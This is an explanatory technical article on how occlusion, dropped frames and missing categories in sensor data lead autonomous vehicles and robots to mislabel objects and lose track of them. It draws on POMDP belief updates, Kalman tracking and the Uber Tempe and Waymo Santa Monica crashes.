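# How incomplete sensor data causes autonomous systems to misclassify objects and lose track of goals

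## What does it mean for a machine to act on incomplete sensor data?

An autonomous system is a machine that uses sensor readings to choose its own movements, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery robot or a factory arm that picks parts out of a bin. Its sensors never cover everything that matters. A parked van may hide the pavement behind it, or a cable may work loose and freeze the camera image. Engineers call this partial observability, meaning that the current readings don't fully determine the state of the world. The machine must still choose an action, even if that action is to stand still, which can be dangerous.

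A sensor gap is any part of the world that matters for a decision but that the sensors currently give no usable information about. The definition includes "usable" because some gaps appear after the data have arrived.

### What the sensors measure

Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*, class cameras as passive sensors because they record whatever light reaches them. Active sensors send out energy and measure the response. Cameras capture colour and lettering, so a system can use them to read road signs, but they depend on the lighting. When the sun is low behind a traffic light, glare can wash out the part of the image that contains the lamps.

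Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance to each point that reflects one. It works in the dark but fails on clear glass, because much of the pulse passes through or bounces off at an angle. A closed glass door can then look like an open doorway.

Radar does the same with radio waves and also gives a good estimate of speed, but it locates objects less precisely. A radar that resolves directions only to within two degrees cannot separate two objects side by side 100 metres away if they are less than about 3.5 metres apart, unless they differ in distance or speed. It can therefore miss a person standing beside a parked car because the car's echo masks theirs.

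Robots also sense their own joint positions and gripper state, which is called proprioception. If a gripper's fingers stop four centimetres apart, something about four centimetres wide is probably between them, but the reading is the same whether the robot has gripped the cup it was sent to fetch or a jar of the same width next to it. Cars have a rough counterpart in the inertial measurement unit, which measures the car's acceleration and rate of turn but nothing outside the vehicle.

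### Four kinds of gap

The most familiar gap is occlusion, in which one object partly or wholly hides another from a sensor. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the system detected them as soon as they began to emerge. According to company figures in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and the child had minor injuries. If Waymo's account is right, the detector worked, but it could not have detected the child before they began to emerge.

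In other cases the data are missing or stale. A lidar that scans ten times a second produces a frame every 100 milliseconds, and *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the detection software takes longer than that to process one. In Apollo, one of the two driving systems examined, the software finishes the old frame, skips to the newest one and discards any that arrived in between, so some measurements are never used even though the lidar works and has a clear view. A frozen camera image is worse, because an old picture of an empty road looks just like a new one.

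An object can also be in plain line of sight and still leave no trace in the readings, like the glass door or a car in fog thick enough to scatter the laser pulses before they reach it. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish this situation from a sensor fault. The device works as designed, but the surroundings exceed what the design can handle, so replacing the lidar would not help.

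Finally, the data may arrive intact but fit none of the software's categories. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". A person pushing a bicycle fits none of these neatly. This is a borderline example of a missing category, because "pedestrian" would have been correct but the system never settled on it.

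Zhao and colleagues instead classify anomalies by cause: faults in the vehicle's other components, failure to cope with the environment, cyber-attacks, and faults or design flaws in the sensors. This scheme helps an engineer trace an anomaly to its source, but it is less useful for a blocked view, which may not produce one. If a child is standing behind a parked van, a lidar can measure the distance to the van correctly and return only normal readings without detecting the child.

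### From detection to movement

Most driving software works in steps, each building on the output of earlier ones. Detection finds that something occupies a patch of space, and classification assigns it to a category. Tracking joins the detections from successive moments into one record, called a track, which holds the object's position, speed, category and past path. It usually relies on a statistical filter to smooth out noise. Prediction extends the track a few seconds into the future. Planning picks a path that stays clear of the predicted ones, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. Some newer systems use a single neural network trained to go from sensor data to movement, so the steps are no longer separate programs, but the network still needs the same information.

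"Goal" has two meanings in this chain. A task goal is the machine's own objective, such as reaching an address or moving a particular cup. An assigned goal is the intention that the software attributes to another road user to predict its path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash describes how Uber's system assigned these goals. An object in a traffic lane that was labelled a vehicle, or newly labelled a bicycle, generally got the goal of driving along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also got no explicit goal, but the system could project a crossing path from their measured speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

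A wrong label could therefore affect braking. Radar detected the woman in Tempe 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. Using lidar, it then labelled her "other", then a vehicle again, and switched back and forth several times before settling on "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software used the goal assigned to her to predict that she would travel straight up the left lane, alongside the car rather than across its path.

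At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, the system placed her fully in the car's path. This triggered a one-second hold on emergency braking, which Uber had built in out of concern about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. No sensor had reported a failure. The car had kept its task goal throughout, following its mapped test route and slowing for a planned right turn. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes.

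Pham and colleagues also produced a failure in which nobody was hit but the car did not achieve its goal. A simulated car running Autoware, the second driving system in their study, normally took 30 seconds to complete a 60-metre trip that ended with a lane change. Then they added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane. With more objects to process, detection slowed down, and the share of frames that took longer than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%. The system dropped those frames. The tracking software treated any object that went undetected for more than a second as gone, and if it detected the object again, it started a new track with no past positions. Predictions from these new tracks were poor and conflicted with the next detections. The conflicts triggered replanning, which used even more computing time. The car stopped and never changed lanes, even when it was safe to do so.

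It is unclear how common this is. On recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, the same team found that dropped frames barely changed the predicted paths. In the worst condition, the average error at the end point grew by 0.34 metres. At most two frames in a row went missing, which left the prediction software enough history. But fewer than a fifth of the cars in those scenes were moving, so the recordings were an easy test. Short dropouts probably do little harm most of the time, but the simulation shows what can happen when they last long enough to break a track.

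The usual test scores would not show the difference. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, runs from 0 to 1, rewarding found objects and penalising false detections. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that such scores treat all errors alike, regardless of how a planner would have had to respond. Missing a car parked on a side street can lower a detector's score as much as missing a car directly ahead.

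### State, observation and belief

To reason precisely about gaps in sensor data, engineers distinguish between state, observation, and belief. The state is the true condition of the relevant world, such as the position and speed of each road user. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment. A belief is the set of probabilities a system assigns to the possible states, given everything it has sensed so far.

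*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the need for the third term with a robot in an office building. Its sensors sometimes report the wrong type of corridor junction, and many junctions look the same even when the reading is correct. The robot may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it kept only its best guess, it would have no record that the floor was uncertain, and so no reason to look for a sign on the wall. A robot with no memory would do even worse, because it must take the same action in every place that looks the same.

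The standard mathematical model for acting on incomplete sensor data is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates it with a frog that jumps between lily pads in fog and is no longer certain which pad it is on. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit model. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Masanao Aoki brought the problem into control theory at about the same time. In 1973, Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* gave an algorithm for computing the best policy when a limited number of decisions remain.

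A POMDP has six parts, written (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible states.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

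"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, with no further influence from the past. The machine's task goal enters through R, for example as a reward for arriving and a large penalty for hitting someone. The aim is to maximise the expected total of future rewards, with later ones counting for somewhat less. Since the machine cannot read off the state, it chooses its action from its belief b. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

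b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the world has moved to each state. The factor O then raises the probability of states that would have made this observation likely and lowers the rest, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a belief computed this way contains all the past information relevant to the decision, so the machine does not need to store its old readings.

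Their worked example has four squares in a row, with the goal on the third. The robot can tell only whether it is on the goal square. It starts on one of the other three, each equally likely, and tries to move east. Each move has a 90% chance of going the intended way and otherwise goes the opposite way, though a move off either end of the row leaves the robot where it is. If the robot does not find the goal after its first move, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. After two identical and seemingly uninformative readings, the robot is fairly confident that it is on square 4. If it is there, it must have started there, because a robot coming from the west would have crossed the goal square and detected it.

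All of this assumes that the designer got the model right. As Monahan notes, a POMDP treats every element as known except the current state. A missing category is represented by a state missing from S. If S has no state for a person pushing a bicycle, the system will give that possibility zero probability, however good its data. A blocked view is represented in O, and a small calculation can show how.

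### A pedestrian beside a van

Suppose a car approaches a parked van, and there is a 0.2 chance that a pedestrian is standing in a certain spot beside it. The car's detector misses a visible pedestrian 10% of the time and correctly reports an empty spot 98% of the time. It now detects no one there. Nobody moves during this instant, so the sum in the formula reduces to the prior chance.

If the car has a clear view of the spot, a pedestrian is there and missed with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The spot is empty and the detector correctly silent with probability 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. The chance of a pedestrian, given the silence, is therefore

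0.02 / (0.02 + 0.784) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%. The silence was good evidence, and it cut the risk to an eighth of what it had been.

If the van hides the spot, the detector will report nothing whether or not a pedestrian is there. The probability of that report is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the fraction and the chance stays at 0.2.

The detector's output is the same in both situations, so software that passes on only a list of detected objects loses the distinction. A planner that treats anything missing from the list as absent will use a 2.5% chance that an object is there when it should use 20%. If the software counts each new frame as fresh evidence, three frames in a row without a detection push the figure below 0.03%, even though the true chance for the hidden spot is still 20%. The model can correct this by making O depend on whether the sensor has a line of sight to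 the spot. If the car assigns a 50% chance to its view being clear, whether or not anyone is there, a single frame without a detection should lower the chance only to about 12%.

The basic mistake behind many failures of driving systems and robots is to treat a place the sensors could not examine as though they had found it empty. This mistake also matters when judging the Santa Monica crash. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car had used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around. Even with prompt detection, the answer depends on how likely a child behind the SUV should have seemed before anyone stepped out, and on whether 17 mph was a sensible speed given that likelihood.

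## Why does a partly sensed object get the wrong label?

A detector can't label a child who is completely hidden behind an SUV. Once a shoulder or the front wheel of a bicycle comes into view, the software has to classify the whole object from that part.

A detector with incomplete data can miss an object entirely or report it in the wrong category. A mislabelled object still has a position and usually a speed, so the planner can avoid where it is now, but the forecast of where it will be in two seconds is less reliable. If the detector misses the object, the planner has neither its position nor its speed. The standard detection score, mAP, obscures this difference because engineers compute it category by category. A cyclist labelled as a pedestrian counts as one missed bicycle and one false pedestrian, although the system has registered that something is there.

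### Too little to tell the categories apart

If a lidar's neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they land about 28 centimetres apart at 80 metres, so a person half a metre wide returns one or two points per scan line. If a parked car covers half of the person, there may be only one point per line, and a signpost can produce the same pattern. Cameras have the same problem when a distant or partly hidden object covers only a few pixels.

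When the visible part of an object fits several categories, the label depends heavily on how common each category is. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, published driving data from Tokyo in which 81.9% of the road users were cars and 4.4% were pedestrians. Before any sensor evidence, a car is therefore almost 19 times as likely as a pedestrian. Even if a pedestrian is ten times as likely as a car to produce the visible fragment, "car" is still the better guess, by nearly two to one. A neural network trained on such data tends to learn these frequencies. Some wrong labels are therefore reasonable guesses from poor evidence, at least if all errors are equally serious, but on a road some errors are more serious than others.

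*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network estimated which way an object was facing while a black rectangle covered a growing share of the box around it. The estimate was within 30 degrees 79.8% of the time with nothing covered and 74.8% of the time at 40% coverage. Accuracy then fell steeply, to 70.8% at 50% coverage, 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. These figures are for orientation, so they don't carry over directly to labels, but a similar drop is plausible because labels also depend on a few distinctive parts. A motorcycle with its engine out of view looks a lot like a bicycle, and the classifier behind the Tokyo data tended to confuse these two, among other pairs, although its top choice was right 96.8% of the time.

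### The occluder gets mixed in

An image-recognition network starts from small areas of the image rather than whole objects. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image and combines their outputs over larger and larger areas. A transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and computes how much weight each patch should give to the others. In both designs, when one object partly blocks another, an area that spans the edge between them yields a mixture of both objects' features.

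Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, laid grey shapes over photographs to test which kinds of occluder did most harm. When solid boxes hid most of the object, a transformer called Swin did almost as well as people. With grids and slanted lines, the gap between Swin and people was about nine percentage points wider at the highest coverage. In a second test, patterns made of blocks 4 pixels wide or smaller hurt Swin more, relative to people, than blocks of 8 pixels or more. Swin divides an image into patches, typically 4 by 4 pixels. The researchers suspect that it can discount a patch that lies wholly on the occluder, whereas a finer pattern puts some of the occluder in nearly every patch. Chain-link fences and hedges are occluders of this finer kind. Each test used only five people and 250 images, so the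 sizes of these effects are rough.

An occluder also hides features that the classifier expects, and a missing feature is evidence against a label only if nothing could be hiding it. If a car seems to have no rear wheel and nothing blocks the view of where the wheel should be, that is evidence against "car", but if a bush covers the place, the missing wheel is no evidence either way. This is the same calculation as for the pedestrian beside the van, applied to parts of an object. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* describes a model in which a part that an occluder could be hiding contributes a log-likelihood of zero, which leaves the odds unchanged, while a part that is missing for no visible reason counts against the hypothesis. The model reproduces the known finding that people recognise an object behind an occluder much more easily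 than the same fragments with the hidden regions erased.

To make that allowance, a system has to recognise the occluder. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, trained 23 network designs on pictures of two items, such as a pullover and a boot, in which one hid 50% to 75% of the other. Some were recurrent, meaning they process an image in several passes and carry information from one pass to the next. Nearly all the recurrent networks identified the hidden item better when they had to name the front item first. The researchers then replaced a network's intermediate state with one computed from a picture with a different front item. This lowered accuracy on the hidden item but barely changed accuracy on the front item, which is good evidence that the network had been using what it computed about the occluder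 to identify the hidden item.

A deep single-pass network did nearly as well as the best recurrent one, so recurrence was not essential. Single-pass networks also did better when they classified the occluder, the item in front, at an earlier layer. Similarly, people identified the hidden item 76.5% of the time after glimpsing the occluder alone, compared with 72.5% after glimpsing a random item. However, only 41 of the 182 online participants passed the quality checks.

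Software can also fail to detect that anything is hidden. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models that take both images and text. When asked whether something partly covered a given object, many scored about as well as chance, and the models tended to answer "no" unless the occlusion was obvious. Newer models have replaced these, and the human baseline came from three volunteers, so the reported gap between models and people is weak evidence about current systems.

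### A list that has to contain the answer

A typical classifier computes a raw score z for each category on its list and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier cannot output "none of these" unless the list has an entry for it. For example, a person pushing a bicycle might score 2.0 for pedestrian, 2.1 for bicycle, 1.0 for vehicle and 0.5 for other. The probabilities are then 37%, 41%, 14% and 8%, so the label is "bicycle". If the first two scores shift slightly in the next frame, to 2.2 and 2.0, the probabilities become 43% for pedestrian and 36% for bicycle, and the label changes to "pedestrian".

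An "unknown" or "other" label helps only if the rest of the software handles it sensibly. Ivanovic and colleagues found that 71.8% of the objects were labeled "unknown" in a large set of Palo Alto drives released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. They also found that the label probabilities in that data were nearly always close to 0 or 1, even though some of the labels later switched. Neural networks often produce such overconfident numbers, and software that uses them cannot distinguish a near tie from a clear case.

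### What the surroundings suggest

When little of an object is visible, the background can determine which label it gets. *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (King, Leeds and colleagues, 2025) uses this deliberately. One of its methods picks a detection network to suit the type of scene, and the other adjusts the detector's scores afterwards to fit the scene. Overall, the methods found more of the partly hidden objects, and a smaller share of their detections were false. The same reliance on context does harm when an object appears where it rarely does, such as a pedestrian in the middle of a fast road.

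An experiment by King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) offers indirect evidence that CNNs rely on such cues without being designed to. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, they laid horizontal stripes over about half of each object in photographs of 80 kinds of object. The stripes were black, or had a colour taken from the object or from the scene around it. Black stripes impaired recognition by the classic CNNs most, and scene-coloured stripes impaired it least.

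The order was reversed for people. The 165 participants scored 93.0% without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. Among the stripe colours, only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant. The networks had to choose among 1,000 categories, while people judged whether two briefly shown pictures contained the same kind of object, so the scores themselves are not comparable.

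The researchers take the result to mean that scene colours help CNNs. Black stripes may also add sharp edges of a kind that was rare in the training images. In either case, training on images with patches can reduce the errors. A small CNN scored 61.6% on images with colour-matched patches. Its score rose to 62.3% when it was trained on images with black patches, and to 65.7% when it was trained on images with colour-matched patches.

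### How a weak detection becomes none

Detectors usually assign each candidate object a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software discards candidates below a threshold. A poor view can lower the confidence enough that the software discards an object the detector had partly recognised.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured this for NIST, the US standards institute, in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph and ran five detectors on the camera images. They set any confidence score below 0.20 to zero, then averaged the five scores. The car passed the test if the average reached 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needed to stop comfortably on a dry road.

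The average easily passed the 0.75 threshold in good weather with a clear view of the sign. When a parked ambulance covered part of the sign, the average was effectively zero at 25.55 metres and did not pass the threshold until the car was within 13.55 metres. The stopping distance allows one second for reaction, during which the car covers 13.4 metres, so the car would have started braking at about the moment it reached the sign. On a rainy night with the sign similarly obstructed, the average climbed to 0.68, then fell to 0.55 three metres later before passing the threshold.

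The detectors were trained for general use, and a real car would often have the sign on its map, so these distances don't describe any particular vehicle. But a limited set of drives with a real car showed the same kind of decline. The averaging rule is also strict. If three detectors report 0.9 and two report nothing, the average is 0.54 and the sign does not count as detected. With a lower threshold, the system would detect more real objects but also more false ones, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow endangers the traffic behind it.

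### How do people compare?

Kassaw and colleagues also came closest to comparing people and networks on equal terms. They cropped images of 23 kinds of object, such as dogs, parrots and zebras, from real videos with real occluders. Twenty people each labelled 200 images from a set of 552, and the networks labelled the same set using the same 23 categories. The researchers excluded the results of the two people who did consistently worse than others on the same images. The table gives the share of correct labels.

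| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin (best network) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| VGG-16 (an older CNN) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet (designed for occlusion) | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Each column covers 184 images, so Swin's shortfall under occlusion is about five images. Swin dates from 2021, and its training on this collection included only unobstructed objects. The network designed for occlusion did worst. The networks that were best on fully visible objects were generally also best on occluded ones, which suggests that progress in ordinary recognition also improves recognition under occlusion.

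So partial occlusion alone does not make machines much worse than people at recognising objects, at least when the occluders are solid. Road scenes are harder than this test because the researchers had removed blurred and small images, and each crop was centred on the object, so the networks did not have to find it.

### From label to assigned goal

Much of the harm from a wrong label comes from the goal that the driving software then assigns to the other road user. Ivanovic and colleagues showed how strongly a label can shape a forecast by taking a scene with one pedestrian and several cars and changing the input to label every road user a pedestrian with certainty. The forecasting network then predicted walking speeds for all of them, even the cars that were already driving, while its forecast for the real pedestrian hardly changed.

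Most forecasting software receives only the most likely category for each road user. In the Lyft data, that category changed for 2.1% of road users during observation. Most of the changes were to or from "unknown", but 14,500 road users switched between two known categories. A nearby car was relabeled a "pedestrian" in the middle of an intersection, and a pedestrian standing beside the test car, waiting to cross, was relabeled a "car". Such errors can last longer than a brief flicker. When the researchers took a majority vote of the labels over half a second, it corrected only 1% to 3% of the switches.

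As a remedy, the researchers gave the forecaster the probabilities of all the categories. In the Tokyo data, the average error three seconds ahead was 1.35 metres, compared with 1.41 metres when the same network received only the most likely category. In the Lyft data, the errors were almost equal, at 0.94 and 0.95 metres, because the overconfident probabilities contained almost no extra information. These averages mostly reflect cars that are easy to classify. For one vehicle whose category was very uncertain, the full probabilities reduced the error at the end of the path by 3.9 metres.

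### The crash in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe worked with single labels, and its software made each change of label costly. On the evening of 18 March 2018 it was driving north on Mill Avenue at about 44 mph, under street lights, when a woman walked her bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. NTSB reconstructed what the system computed about her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
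|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

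After every change of label except the last, the system treated her as stationary, because it had discarded her past positions. Between changes, it placed her safely in the lane to the car's left. While she was labelled "other", with no assigned goal, the software ignored her unless she was directly in the car's path, which in practice is close to not detecting her. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the system never predicted that she would move into the car's lane.

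The software had lost useful information before the labels started to switch. At 5.6 seconds, the radar had estimated the woman's speed. When the lidar picked her up 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history or known speed.

The NTSB says the software never labeled the woman a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the system was not designed to handle jaywalking pedestrians. Yet the agency also says the software could predict a path for pedestrians away from crosswalks, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Both statements can be true if her location influenced the label itself and outweighed her shape. The NTSB did not publish the classifier's scores, and a near tie between categories could also have caused the switching between labels.

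The Tempe crash is an unusual case of incomplete sensor data because no sensor had failed, and technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. The system had no category with a matching assigned goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and its software had discarded the object's history.

### Was there time to stop?

At 44 mph, a car covers 19.7 metres per second. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and at that rate a stop takes v/a = 2.8 seconds and v²/2a = 28 metres. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so reaching full force took 1.4 seconds. With that build-up included, a stop takes about 3.5 seconds and 41 metres.

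According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, which was ample distance to stop. Even at 2.5 seconds, it had roughly 47 metres left. The software labelled the object a bicycle at that moment, which would have been good enough if it had also predicted that the bicycle was crossing. The fatal error at that point was more in the goal the software assigned to the object than in the label.

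At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and could not stop in time within its braking limits. Uber's software classed any situation that required harder braking as an emergency. It then began a one-second hold, during which it checked the hazard and looked for another path without alerting the operator. If braking within the limits could still prevent a crash after the hold, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

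The hold and the braking limits both affected the outcome. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds within its limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Tempe police estimated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². Braking that hard after the one-second hold would also have reduced the impact speed by only a few mph. With neither the hold nor the limits, the car could have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. With a realistic brake delay, it would have hit her, but much more slowly.

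Uber relied on the human operator to handle such emergencies. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause of the crash. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber's system had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies.

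By the time testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had changed its braking as well as how its software handled an object's history. The software no longer held back braking, braked hard even when that could only reduce the force of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency. Assuming the 7 m/s² limit on deceleration stayed the same, the changes to Uber's braking would have cut the impact speed in Tempe to about 23 mph, even with recognition only 1.2 seconds before impact.

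Uber also ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash and reported the result to the NTSB. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, with over twice the distance it needed to stop.

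If Uber's result is right, the sensors had provided enough information. We can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from keeping the history, because the new version included other changes and the engineers already knew the scene. Uber said false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

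## What happens to an object once no sensor registers it?

In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the woman's past positions while its sensors still had her in view. When an object goes completely out of view, a system has only stored positions like these. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second passes behind a parked van 5 metres long while a car waits across the road. The car's sensors can't detect her for about 3.6 seconds. The car's tracking software, or tracker, determines whether it still has a record of her when she comes out.

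### How a tracker works

For every frame, a conventional tracker first predicts where each object should be now, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter stores and updates a best estimate of quantities such as position and speed, along with how uncertain each estimate is. The simplest version assumes that objects keep a constant velocity. If the pedestrian was 10 metres along the pavement in the last frame, it predicts 10.14 metres a tenth of a second later.

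The tracker then matches its predictions to the new detections, pairing those that lie close together or look alike. Each match corrects the track. The filter moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction to the detection, and the share of the distance it moves is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the detection. If the two are equally reliable, the new estimate lies halfway between them.

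Some detections and tracks remain unmatched. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) presents a tracker for drone video that handles them with typical rules. A confident detection without a track starts a new, tentative one. The tracker confirms it after several matches in a row but deletes it if it misses one before then, which removes false detections that last a single frame. A confirmed track without a match continues on prediction alone, and the tracker deletes it only after a set number of consecutive misses.

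### How quickly the position becomes uncertain

While the pedestrian is behind the van, the tracker keeps predicting but has nothing to correct its predictions with. Take only her position along the pavement. Suppose that at the last detection the typical error was 0.2 metres in position and 0.5 metres per second in speed, and that she may also speed up or slow down at random. After t seconds, the variance of her predicted position is

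σ² = 0.2² + (0.5t)² + 0.1t³

The first term, 0.2², comes from the original error in position. The middle term comes from the error in speed, which makes the prediction less accurate every second. The last term represents her random changes of speed (the 0.1 is an illustrative value) and grows fastest over long gaps.

| Seconds out of view | Typical error σ | Range that contains her 95% of the time |
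|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 m | ± 0.4 m |
| 1 | 0.6 m | ± 1.2 m |
| 2 | 1.4 m | ± 2.7 m |
| 4 | 3.2 m | ± 6.3 m |

After four seconds she could be anywhere along almost 13 metres of pavement. The growing uncertainty also gives the next detection more weight. If detections have a typical error of 0.2 metres, K is about 0.5 at 0.1 seconds after the last sighting and 0.98 at two seconds, by which point the track jumps almost all the way to the new detection. That is right if the detection is of the same woman, but if it is of somebody else, the track now follows the wrong person.

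Measurements on real traffic show a similar pattern. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang et al., 2026) removed stretches from recorded paths of road users and reconstructed them, mostly by extrapolating. The average error was 0.14 metres for gaps of up to two seconds, 0.52 metres for two to four seconds and 1.11 metres for four to six. In the longest gaps, one reconstruction in ten was off by more than 3.2 metres. These averages understate the error for moving objects, because about half of the objects were stationary and nearly all of those were easy to reconstruct. For objects moving in a straight line, the average error was 1.09 metres.

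### Deleting a track too early or too late

A tracker that runs ten times a second and deletes a track after ten misses will lose the pedestrian after one second, long before she reaches the end of the van. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that runs detection and tracking at about 30 frames a second, where the same setting would delete the track after a third of a second. When the pedestrian reappears, the tracker starts a new track. A single camera or lidar detection gives a position but no speed, so the system needs more frames to tell that she is walking towards the road.

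Keeping the track of an unseen object for longer can cause other errors. If a pedestrian went into a shop while a van hid her, her track would continue along the pavement without her, and the car might brake for nobody. The wide range of positions where she could be may also include other pedestrians, and the system could assign her identity and past path to one of them. On a road, losing track of a real person is usually worse than continuing to track one who has gone, though needless braking is dangerous too.

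Some trackers try to re-identify a lost object when it reappears. *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) notes that predicted positions drift during an occlusion, so position alone may not be enough to recognise a returning target. Its tracker compares the whole path of a new track with the projected paths of missing targets. If one fits, the tracker gives the new track that target's identity and history.

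A tracker may keep a hidden object in memory without reporting it to the planner. The tracker in *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) stores tracks that have no current detection, which prevents needless changes of identity, but it outputs only tracks that have one. A planner that received this output would act as though a woman hidden behind a van had gone, even though the tracker still stored her track.

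A simple count of misses also ignores whether the sensor had a clear view each time. Some filters therefore give every track a probability r that the object still exists, and after a miss they replace it with

r′ = r(1 − p) / (1 − rp)

where p is the chance that the sensor would have detected the object if it were there. Suppose r is 0.9. In clear view, with p at 0.9, one miss lowers it to 0.47, a second to 0.08 and a third to below 0.01. Behind the van p is zero, and r stays at 0.9 however many frames go by. *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026) uses this rule for robots that track one another. A robot beyond sensor range keeps its existence probability, while false tracks within range fade away.

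The same rule works for occlusion, but only if the system knows which places it can see. Even while a person is hidden, a sensible filter lowers r a little over time, because the person may have gone into a shop.

### Why learned driving systems lose hidden objects

Many newer driving systems have no written rule for deleting a track. SparseDrive, for example, is a neural network that takes images from six cameras and produces detections, forecasts and a driving plan. It represents each possible object as a query, a list of numbers that it carries from frame to frame and updates using new images. How long the network keeps a query after the object disappears depends on what it learned in training.

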